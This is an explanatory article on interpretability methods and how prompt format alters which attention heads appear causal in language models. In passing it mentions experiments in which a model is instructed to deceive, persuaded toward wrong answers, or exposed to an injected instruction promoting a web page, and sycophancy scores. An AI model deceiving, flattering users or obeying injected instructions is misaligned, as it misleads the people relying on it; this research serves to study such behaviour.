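# How multiple-choice and open-ended prompts change which parts of a language model appear causal

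## Prompt format and the search for causes inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Researchers studying a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, usually start with a behaviour, such as giving the opposite of a word, and look for the internal parts that cause it. They need a prompt to elicit the behaviour, and they can pose the same task in more than one format. A multiple-choice prompt lists labelled options and asks for one of them, usually by its letter, while an open-ended prompt lists no options, so the model must produce the answer itself.

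Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts can change a model's test scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on otherwise identical items in both formats. Scores were higher with open-ended prompts by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, scores were 9.2 points higher with multiple choice. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and the open-ended ones by using a second model as judge, so the gaps reflect the combined effect of the prompt and the scoring method. These results don't show whether format also changes which internal parts of a model appear responsible for an answer. Testing that requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output,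 and most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### One antonym, two prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wrote multiple-choice and open-ended prompts for seven relations between words, including antonyms. Each prompt gives a few worked examples and then a query. Here is one of their words in both formats.

| | Open-ended format | Multiple-choice format |
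|---|---|---|
| Query | Q: spherical A: | Q: spherical A: ? (a) unconstitutional (b) flat (c) demand (d) healthy |
| Options on the page | none | four: the right word and three random answers to other antonym items |
| Token the model should produce | flat | b |
| Last token before the answer | the colon after "A" | the opening bracket after "Response:" |
| Worked examples before the query | 5 | 3 |
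| Vocabulary words in the whole prompt | 11 | 20, plus the option letters |
| Score from blind guessing | close to zero | 1 in 4 |

The relation between the words is almost the only thing that stays the same across the two formats. The last token is particularly important because the model forms its prediction there and most of the measurements described below are taken there. Comparing the formats therefore means comparing a vector computed at a colon with one computed at a bracket. The answers also differ in kind, since "b", unlike "flat", changes its meaning from one prompt to the next. "Spherical" also has several defensible opposites, so in the open-ended format a model may give "flat" less probability because it gives more to another good answer.

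Multiple-choice prompts differ from open-ended ones in several ways at once, and researchers can separate some of these differences. Opiełka and colleagues also wrote a version that lists the four words without letters and asks for the word itself, which keeps the options in the prompt but changes the token the model should produce.

### The residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a vector standing for the token, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information through it. In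 the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream at the last token after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number j.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a vector from the stream at each available token and takes a weighted average of these vectors, giving more weight to tokens that better match the current one. It then transforms the average and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the antonym prompt, information about the worked examples can reach the final colon or bracket only through attention heads. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one head's contribution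 without changing the rest of the sum. There are 448 heads to test in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads, and 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

By the last layer, the choice of "flat" or "b" depends on a single vector of several thousand numbers. This vector is a sum that includes whatever the model has computed about both the relation and the layout of the prompt.

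### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied to the components of language models. That paper gives the example of a drug that affects patients both directly and indirectly, by leading them to take aspirin. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin or, in a language model, through a head or a layer.

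Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the familiar three-run version of the procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using facts such as the city where the Space Needle is. Todd and colleagues adapted it to tasks that a prompt teaches by example, such as giving a word's antonym.

1. In the clean run the model receives *hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?* and the researcher stores each head's output at the last token. Averaging over many such prompts gives a mean output $\bar a_{\ell j}$ for every head.
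2. In the corrupted run the examples no longer show any relation: *house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?* The probability of "dirty" falls.
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with its stored mean. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

Let $P_{\text{corr}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer y on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, and let $P_{\text{patch}}(y)$ be the probability it gives to y on the same prompt once the researcher has patched one head. The indirect effect of that head is the gain in probability:

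$$\mathrm{IE}(a_{\ell j}) = P_{\text{patch}}(y) - P_{\text{corr}}(y)$$

If "dirty" has a probability of 5% in the corrupted run and 30% in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.25. The average indirect effect is the mean over all corrupted prompts $\tilde P_d$ of a dataset d, and then over all datasets D:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_d} \mathrm{IE}(a_{\ell j})$$

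Ranking the heads by this number gives a shortlist of causes, and Todd and colleagues call the sum of the top few heads' outputs a function vector. Across more than 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues found that corrupting the subject lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one internal state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points.

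Prompt format affects these formulas in several places. The stored mean keeps whatever the clean prompts have in common, including their layout if they all share one. The outer average can also hide differences between formats. A head with an effect of 0.3 in two formats and none in a third scores 0.2 and may still rank near the top. Todd and colleagues computed the average on open-ended English prompts, whereas Opiełka and colleagues averaged over all their formats, so the two rankings measure slightly different things. The largest possible effect also depends on format. If a corrupted multiple-choice prompt leads the model to assign roughly equal probability to four letters, the right one already has a probability of about 0.25, and patching can add at most about 0.75.

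Activation patching locates the parts of a model that respond to the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that process the language. If the clean and corrupted prompts are both multiple choice, patching will therefore tend to miss parts that handle lettered options the same way in both. If one is multiple choice and the other open-ended, the patch also traces the effects of format. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching results do not support claims about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

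The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary. The first test can miss a head if the model also needs a second head that is still corrupted, and the second test can miss a head if another can produce the answer without it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the method of corrupting the prompt and the measure of success can each change the result, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Finding two different lists of parts also does not necessarily mean that there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted many circuits (small sets of components and connections that account for most of a behaviour)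 for one copying task and found that different circuits did the same computation.

### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It amounts to a direction w in the space of the residual stream, and its score for an activation h is the dot product w·h. The simplest way to get such a direction is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used to separate true statements from false ones:

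$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean activation over the examples that have the property, and $\mu^-$ is the mean over those that lack it. An example is classified as having the property if its score is above the midpoint between the two classes. The usual alternative, logistic regression, looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, and may tilt the direction to cancel some other feature that varies in the data. In LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means was about as accurate as other probes and had more causal influence on the outputs.

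A steering vector often comes from the same subtraction, but the researcher adds it to the stream instead of using it to read the stream. This changes h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and wrote them as multiple-choice prompts so that the two members of a pair differ by a single token. That is good experimental practice, but it means that a standard method for building steering vectors uses activations from only one format. The wording of the pairs does affect the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt.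 All seven worked on average, and none clearly beat the rest, but the vectors often pointed in different directions.

The best direction for reading a concept from a model (probing) is not in general the best one for changing the model's output (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference of means than the best probing direction was.

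### Readable here, used here

A successful probe shows that information can be read at a given place in the model, but not that the model uses it there. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this disconnect among the method's main limitations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

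Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive while judging factual statements True or False, split its activations into thousands of features, and compared the effects of removing three groups of equal size. The first group contained features that had large weights in a truth probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive. Over five repeats, removing about two dozen of these flipped 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for features that had only the large probe weights and 1.0% for random features. With 54 features, the first group flipped 27%. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use some of what the probe read. But the probe's largest weights were a poor guide to what the model relied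 on, at least in this one model, at one layer and on one task.

Patching and steering both change a model's activations, so they can support claims about what the model uses to produce its answer. If adding a steering vector changes the answer, this shows that the output responds to a change in that direction, but not that the model ever makes such a change on its own.

### The format confound in two numbers

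A format confound is a difference in format that goes together with the difference under study, so that either could explain the result. A toy residual stream with two coordinates is enough to show the damage. Let the first coordinate carry the concept, +1 for concept 1 and −1 for concept 2. Let the second carry the format, +3 for multiple choice and −3 for open-ended. Now suppose a researcher collects concept 1 only from multiple-choice prompts and concept 2 only from open-ended ones. The two means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and their difference is

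$$w = (1, 3) - (-1, -3) = (2, 6)$$

The midpoint between the means is zero, so the probe reads a positive score as concept 1 and a negative score as concept 2.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1, multiple choice (in the data) | (1, 3) | 2 + 18 = +20 | concept 1, correct |
| Concept 2, open-ended (in the data) | (−1, −3) | −2 − 18 = −20 | concept 2, correct |
| Concept 2, multiple choice (new) | (−1, 3) | −2 + 18 = +16 | concept 1, wrong |
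| Concept 1, open-ended (new) | (1, −3) | 2 − 18 = −16 | concept 2, wrong |

The probe is always right on prompts like those in its data and always wrong on the other two combinations of concept and format. Testing it on prompts held back from the same data would not reveal this, because they have the same pairing of concept and format. Logistic regression would give the same direction, because the boundary with the widest margin between (1, 3) and (−1, −3) is perpendicular to the line joining them. A researcher who paired the concepts and formats the other way round would get (2, −6). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.8, so two studies of the same concept in the same model would report nearly opposite directions for it.

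The vector (2, 6) is no better for steering. Adding it to the open-ended state for concept 2 gives (1, 3), the multiple-choice state for concept 1. This changes both the concept and the format, so either could cause a change in the model's answer.

Real datasets can have this structure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark, as is common practice. The abductive items had two answer options, and the others had four. The probe was 100% accurate, as was a second probe that only had to identify the benchmark.

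When both concepts appear in both formats, the means in the toy example become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), reflects only the concept. This result assumes that the model represents the concept on the same coordinate in both formats. A real model might use one coordinate in open-ended prompts and another in multiple choice. A direction found in either format would then fail in the other, even with carefully balanced prompts, because of how the model represents the concept rather than a flaw in the study.

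## What a multiple-choice question makes a model compute

A model asked for the opposite of "spherical" has to work out an answer, such as "flat", and output it. If the prompt lists four words labeled with letters, the model must also compare each word with the query, pick one, find its letter and output that letter. Knowledge of antonyms helps only with the comparison. The other steps are much the same for questions about antonyms, sociology or law, so a part of the model that performs one of these steps can affect the answers in all three subjects.

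Some models have the knowledge but fail at the other steps. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave models the sentence "Corn is yellow" and asked what colour corn is. After three worked examples, every model they tested produced the right word every time. When the prompt listed four lettered colours and asked for a letter, some of the same models did badly. Olmo 7B went from near chance to near-perfect on the lettered task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar gap on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model got 26%, about chance, when scored on the letter, but 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% on the letter and 65% on the text.

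Word order makes the lettered task harder. These models process text from left to right, and each position can receive information only from earlier ones. In "(b) flat", the letter comes before the word, so the position of "b" can't receive information about "flat". The first positions that can represent the whole option are its last token and the line break after it. The model therefore needs the option's content from the end of the option and its letter from the beginning.

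### Correct-letter heads and content-gatherer heads

Lieberum and colleagues made the first detailed study of these steps, in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a closed model from Google DeepMind with 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They used six MMLU topics on which the model does well. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each part adds directly to the logit of each letter (a logit is the score a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities):

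$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

Here f(p) is the part's output on prompt p, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is a scaling factor. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the mean over A, B, C and D. A part that raises the logits of all four letters equally scores zero, so the measure leaves out effects that only make the model more likely to answer with a letter. They noticed several such parts and set them aside.

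Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks made up 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching the activations of all 45 from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's accuracy. The two prompts were independently drawn questions with different correct letters, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the question that supplied the activations. So if C was correct for that question, the patched model tended to answer C to the other question, where C was wrong. The 45 activations must carry something like "the answer is C", but they need not carry anything about what option C said.

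At the last token, the correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Content-gatherer heads attend to the end of the right option's text and write a signal into the last token's residual stream, which the correct-letter heads use to find the letter. The main content-gatherer head, head 18 in layer 24, has little direct effect on the letters' logits but a large total effect when patched. Lieberum and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as preliminary and did not establish how content-gatherer heads find the right text.

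Lieberum and colleagues also tested what the correct-letter heads respond to. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and attends most where they match best. The researchers compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the dimensions encode "the nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference, as they would expect if the guess were right. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With digits, Chinchilla did poorly on the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. "The nth item" is therefore at best a partial description, and the function of these heads depends on the labels even within the multiple-choice format.

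### Heads that choose an option

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for the choosing step in 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored option i, with label $d_i$, by the match between a head's query at the last token, N, and its key at the line break after the option, $t_i$:

$$S(d_i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

The head's choice is the option with the highest score. The score omits the usual adjustment for the distance between tokens, so it measures the match in content more than position. Tulchinskii and colleagues picked the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this head chose the right ending 64.0% of the time on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 39.2% for the model's own answers. On MMLU the gap was much smaller, 62.5%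 against 59.1%. Each question also included "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct, so picking the most accurate head favours one that ignores them.

They call these select-and-copy heads, because each one selects an option and copies information from it. Setting the outputs of all these heads to zero in Llama 3.1 8B reduced multiple-choice accuracy to near chance, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads did not. They interpret the gap between the heads' choices and the model's answers as knowledge that the model has but fails to express. That is plausible, since information about the right option is clearly present in the middle layers, but the score shows only that a query and a key match, not where the model computed that the option was right.

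*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) traced the choice further back. The researchers gave four models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or an argument for a particular wrong answer. They kept the cases in which the argument changed the answer, then copied one attention head's output at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run. In Llama 3 8B, copying head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12.00 for the next-best head. The paper calls the few heads with very large effects "decision heads".

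A decision head seems mostly to pass on a choice made in earlier layers. When Sun and colleagues restored only where head 24 attends, without changing the information it reads there, the right answer still gained 42.10 points. The head's output falls into four clusters, one for each option, and these clusters already exist at the option tokens before the head reads them. Which option it attends to depends largely on a single direction in the representation of each option's tokens. Adding that direction to the head's key at the end of an option makes the model choose that option more often. Attention heads in earlier layers, which read the key words of the persuasive argument, alter this direction before the decision head acts.

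Sun and colleagues distinguish this step from finding the letter. A decision head attends to the end of an option's text and copies which option it is, while a correct-letter head attends to a letter and copies that letter. The heads in Chinchilla most similar to decision heads are therefore the content-gatherer heads.

In Qwen3 4B, patching two decision heads in the same layer recovered 28.00 and 36.01 points separately but 79.69 points together, more than the sum. Patching one head at a time therefore understates their combined effect.

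### From the chosen option to its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues asked at which layer the answer letter becomes fixed. They ran the same question twice, with the right answer listed under A in one prompt and under B in the other. They then copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying it at layer 24 switched the answer. A single attention head caused the effect at that layer. The letter's score rose mainly later, at layers 26 and 29, and only one to four heads per layer contributed noticeably to any answer letter. The feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all the letters together and did little to separate them.

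The two steps are easier to distinguish when the options have unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first gave probability to A, B, C and D, and the model switched to the correct letters only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. In another test, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right answer in the same position and patched between a prompt labelled with letters and one labelled with digits. Layer 29 again stood out. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

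Other researchers have proposed the same order. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also describes multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation, and credits Mueller and colleagues with the idea that a model finds the answer's place in the list and then looks up the symbol there. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites 2026 work by Wong and colleagues as evidence that models select an answer's content before mapping it to a symbol. The layers involved vary between models, and Chinchilla's failure with digits suggests that the second step can be much less general than the first.

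### Changing only the labels

If finding and producing a label is a separate step, changing the labels should affect accuracy even when the question and options stay the same. Yang, Jian and Li (2025) tested this in *Option Symbol Matters* with five models and four sets of labels, and they call the resulting differences option-symbol bias. These are some of their results on RACE-Middle, a reading-comprehension test, as percentages of correct answers.

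| Model | A, B, C, D | i, ii, iii, iv | 1, 2, 3, 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.93 | 26.04 | 39.13 | 49.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.84 | 80.08 | 82.87 | 84.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.48 | 65.67 | 76.74 | 77.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.36 | 54.46 | 79.32 | 79.04 |

Yang and colleagues found an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the best and worst labels, with a maximum of 25.90. Most of this gap comes from the Roman numerals. Over all 15 combinations of model and test, the average works out at 11.8 points with the numerals and 3.6 without them. The choice among ordinary labels therefore matters less than the 10-point average suggests, though Llama 2 7B's scores still differ by about 10 points between digits and x1 to x4 on both reading tests.

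Yang and colleagues then patched heads between prompts that differed only in their labels. In Llama 2 7B, the heads with the largest effects were between layers 15 and 25, and the top two, in layers 18 and 24, attended mainly to the labels. Tulchinskii and colleagues had found their best select-and-copy heads for the same model in layer 14, which fits a model that chooses an option first and labels it afterwards. Setting the label-sensitive heads to zero slightly improved accuracy, whereas removing the heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues considered important caused a near-total loss of accuracy. The two groups measured importance differently, Tulchinskii and colleagues by how well a head picks the right option and Yang and colleagues by how strongly it responds to a change of symbols.

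Labels have similar effects in models that answer questions about images. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets, using 48 formats that differed in labels and punctuation. They also measured how decisively certain heads attend to one label, using the gap between the highest and second-highest attention weights. Accuracy was higher for sets of labels with larger gaps, with correlations of 0.930 on one dataset and 0.934 on another. But they computed these correlations over only four and five sets of labels and did not intervene on the heads, so the result is suggestive at most.

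Their evidence about tokens is more concrete. Some models' tokenisers merge the opening bracket and letter of a label such as "(A)" into one token, so the bare "A" that the model should output never appears as a label in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was on average 43.4% lower in formats where this kind of merging happened, while Qwen2.5-VL was unaffected. Researchers who compare heads across two label formats could mistake an effect of the tokeniser for a difference in how the model reasons.

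Rosenthal and colleagues also gave each model its own open-ended answer along with the multiple-choice question. Accuracy still varied with the format, even though that answer supplied most of the reasoning in advance. When they removed the options and had a language model judge the free answers, the ranking of the seven models changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across three datasets.

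### What patching in one format can establish

Patching head 24 of layer 17 in Llama 3 8B restores the correct answer on the factual questions that Sun and colleagues used. A researcher with only those questions might conclude that the head retrieves facts, but Sun and colleagues repeated the search on two other tasks. In one, the model chooses the best web page for a search query while an injected instruction promotes one of the pages. The other uses BBQ, a set of questions about short passages, in which added evidence makes a definite answer possible. The table gives the average percentage-point gain in the probability of the reference answer and the head's rank among all heads in the model.

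| Model and head | Factual questions | Choosing a web page | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17, head 24 | 47.28 (1st) | 32.19 (1st) | 40.99 (1st) |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 29, head 11 | 65.72 (1st) | 27.57 (2nd) | 47.26 (1st) |
| OLMo 2 7B, layer 18, head 19 | 36.42 (1st) | 21.17 (1st) | 30.53 (2nd) |

The three tasks draw on different knowledge, but all of them ask for one of a few lettered options, so the simplest explanation is that these heads select options. The heads do influence the answers to factual questions, but it would be a mistake to name them after the subject of those questions.

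Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so it can also miss the knowledge needed to answer the question. In the comparison by Wiegreffe and colleagues, corn is yellow in both runs and only the position of "yellow" changes. This is the right design for finding out how a model handles letters, but the results could miss the heads that supply the colour of corn.

Removing heads is similarly ambiguous. If accuracy falls to chance without the select-and-copy heads, those heads may hold the knowledge, or they may be the only route by which knowledge from elsewhere reaches the answer. A multiple-choice task that needs no knowledge can help separate these possibilities. Lieberum and colleagues asked Chinchilla which of four options matched a given word fragment, and found that it used largely the same parts as on MMLU. Tulchinskii and colleagues used a similar task, and four heads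 in Llama 3.1 8B that did well on it also beat the model's own answers on all four real tests. A head that is just as important when the task needs no knowledge is unlikely to be where knowledge is stored.

This control works less well in the other direction. Heads chosen on the word-matching task did well on MMLU but fell behind on HellaSwag and on a test about dialogues, where the options are longer and harder to compare. So a head that matters on a real test but not on the word-matching task might contribute knowledge, or it might just help the model choose between long options.

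None of these experiments shows what the same heads do when the prompt lists no options. Select-and-copy heads could do nothing there, or they could do something similar, such as picking a name out of a passage and copying it. Sun and colleagues leave open whether their circuit governs free-form answers, and Lieberum and colleagues limit their conclusions about individual heads to the prompts they tested. Calling these heads "multiple-choice heads" would therefore go beyond the evidence, as would calling them "fact heads". To find out what they do, researchers have to measure the same heads on the same task in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues did this for relations such as antonyms and found that some heads mattered only in multiple choice.

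## One concept in three formats: which attention heads carry it

Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. They posed each one in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, 1,050 in total, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and to Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

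They then scored every attention head on how much it helps the model produce the right answer and on how well its outputs group the prompts by concept across formats. Most of the heads that score highest on the first measure are not among the highest on the second. A smaller study by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, had already found a similar result with three verbal concepts and the two Llama models. It used some different settings, which helps rule out a few explanations of the later results.

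### Function vectors

To build the function vector for a task t, Todd and colleagues take the heads with the largest average indirect effects, the set $\mathcal{A}$, and add up their mean outputs at the last token of prompts that demonstrate the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the translation vector differ only in what these heads output. The set has 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The GPT-J heads attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples.

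Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make a model perform a task without any examples. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on a bare query word from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries it answers correctly when given examples. Todd and colleagues also tried 20 other prompt templates, and average accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. Those templates changed the prefixes and separators around the word pairs, a much smaller change than adding a list of options. Later work has still tended to treat the function vector as the model's representation of the task itself. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, describes "FV heads" as encoding and transporting such representations, and scores heads by their average effect over 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks.

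Opiełka and colleagues add up the heads' outputs on a single prompt instead of their mean outputs, so each of the 1,050 prompts has its own function vector. They also use far fewer heads in their comparisons: five in Llama 3.1 70B, two in Qwen 2.5 72B and one in each of the smaller models, where the function vector is just that head's output.

### Representational similarity analysis and concept vectors

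The second score comes from representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. Researchers describe a representation by a matrix of the distances between responses to different stimuli. They can then compare this matrix with the one that a hypothesis predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

Here the stimuli are prompts and the responses are one head's outputs at the last token. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between its outputs $v_i$ and $v_k$ for every pair of prompts. They also write down a design matrix D, which contains 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they do not. The head's concept score is Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the two matrices, counting each pair once:

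$$R_{ik} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_i \rVert\,\lVert v_k \rVert}, \qquad \text{concept score} = \rho(R, D)$$

Replacing D with a matrix that marks pairs of prompts with the same question type, open-ended or multiple choice, gives a format score. An example with four prompts and two invented heads shows how the scores work.

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Same format | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
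| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

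Head A has a concept score of 0.83 and a format score of 0, and head B has the reverse. Neither head can score 1, because the design matrix contains only zeros and ones and so has many ties. Head B carries some information about the concept despite its concept score of 0. Among the four pairs that differ in format, its outputs are slightly more alike when the concept is the same. The score doesn't reflect this because the similarities between prompts in the same format are much larger.

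A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores. The score measures how well a head's outputs group by concept overall, and only 45% of the same-concept pairs among the 1,050 prompts combine a multiple-choice prompt with an open-ended one. The others are pairs within one format or across two languages, so a head can score fairly well even if multiple choice changes its output a lot.

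### Same concept, different vectors

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by type of format. Those from the same type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, although they covered different concepts. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a cosine similarity close to zero. Concept vectors clustered mainly by concept, but also more weakly by type of format, with a mean similarity of 0.55 within each type. In all four models, concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower format scores than function vectors.

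Changing the language had a smaller effect than adding answer options. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors for open-ended prompts clustered by concept across languages, while those for multiple-choice prompts clustered together regardless of concept. The concept vectors had a mean similarity of 0.8 between prompts for the same concept in different languages, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

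Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the near-orthogonality had a trivial cause, such as the different last token or kind of answer. They used their unlettered version of the multiple-choice prompts, which ends with a colon and asks for a word, as the open-ended prompts do. The function vectors for multiple choice still formed a separate cluster, so neither the letter answer nor the final bracket can fully explain the result.

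The number of worked examples also differs between the formats, which could matter. Opiełka and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B's concept vectors cluster by surface features when the prompt has one example and increasingly by concept when it has more, with the biggest change between one example and two. But they used five examples in every format in that study, and the function vectors for multiple choice were still separate from those for the other formats. They also used 100 heads for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the result does not depend on choosing five heads.

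The two remaining explanations are the options themselves and the wording around them. The multiple-choice prompts in the later study use "Instruction" and "Response" as well as "Q" and "A". The unlettered version keeps both the options and this wording, so it can't separate their effects, but an open-ended prompt with the same wording would. The options seem the more likely cause, because the function vectors in Todd and colleagues' experiments still worked reasonably well when the wording changed, whereas a list of options changes the task from producing a word to choosing one.

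### Different heads at the top of each ranking

Opiełka and colleagues also compared which heads rank highest on each of the two scores. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share among their top 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The last column gives the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share on average.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
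| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

They conclude that function vectors and concept vectors come from largely different heads. This holds for the one to five heads that make up the vectors, but two unrelated rankings of Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads would also be expected to share none of their top five. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what would be expected by chance. Some of this excess may arise only because both kinds of head are most common in similar layers. The table therefore supports the claim that the heads are mostly different, but not that the two groups are fully separate.

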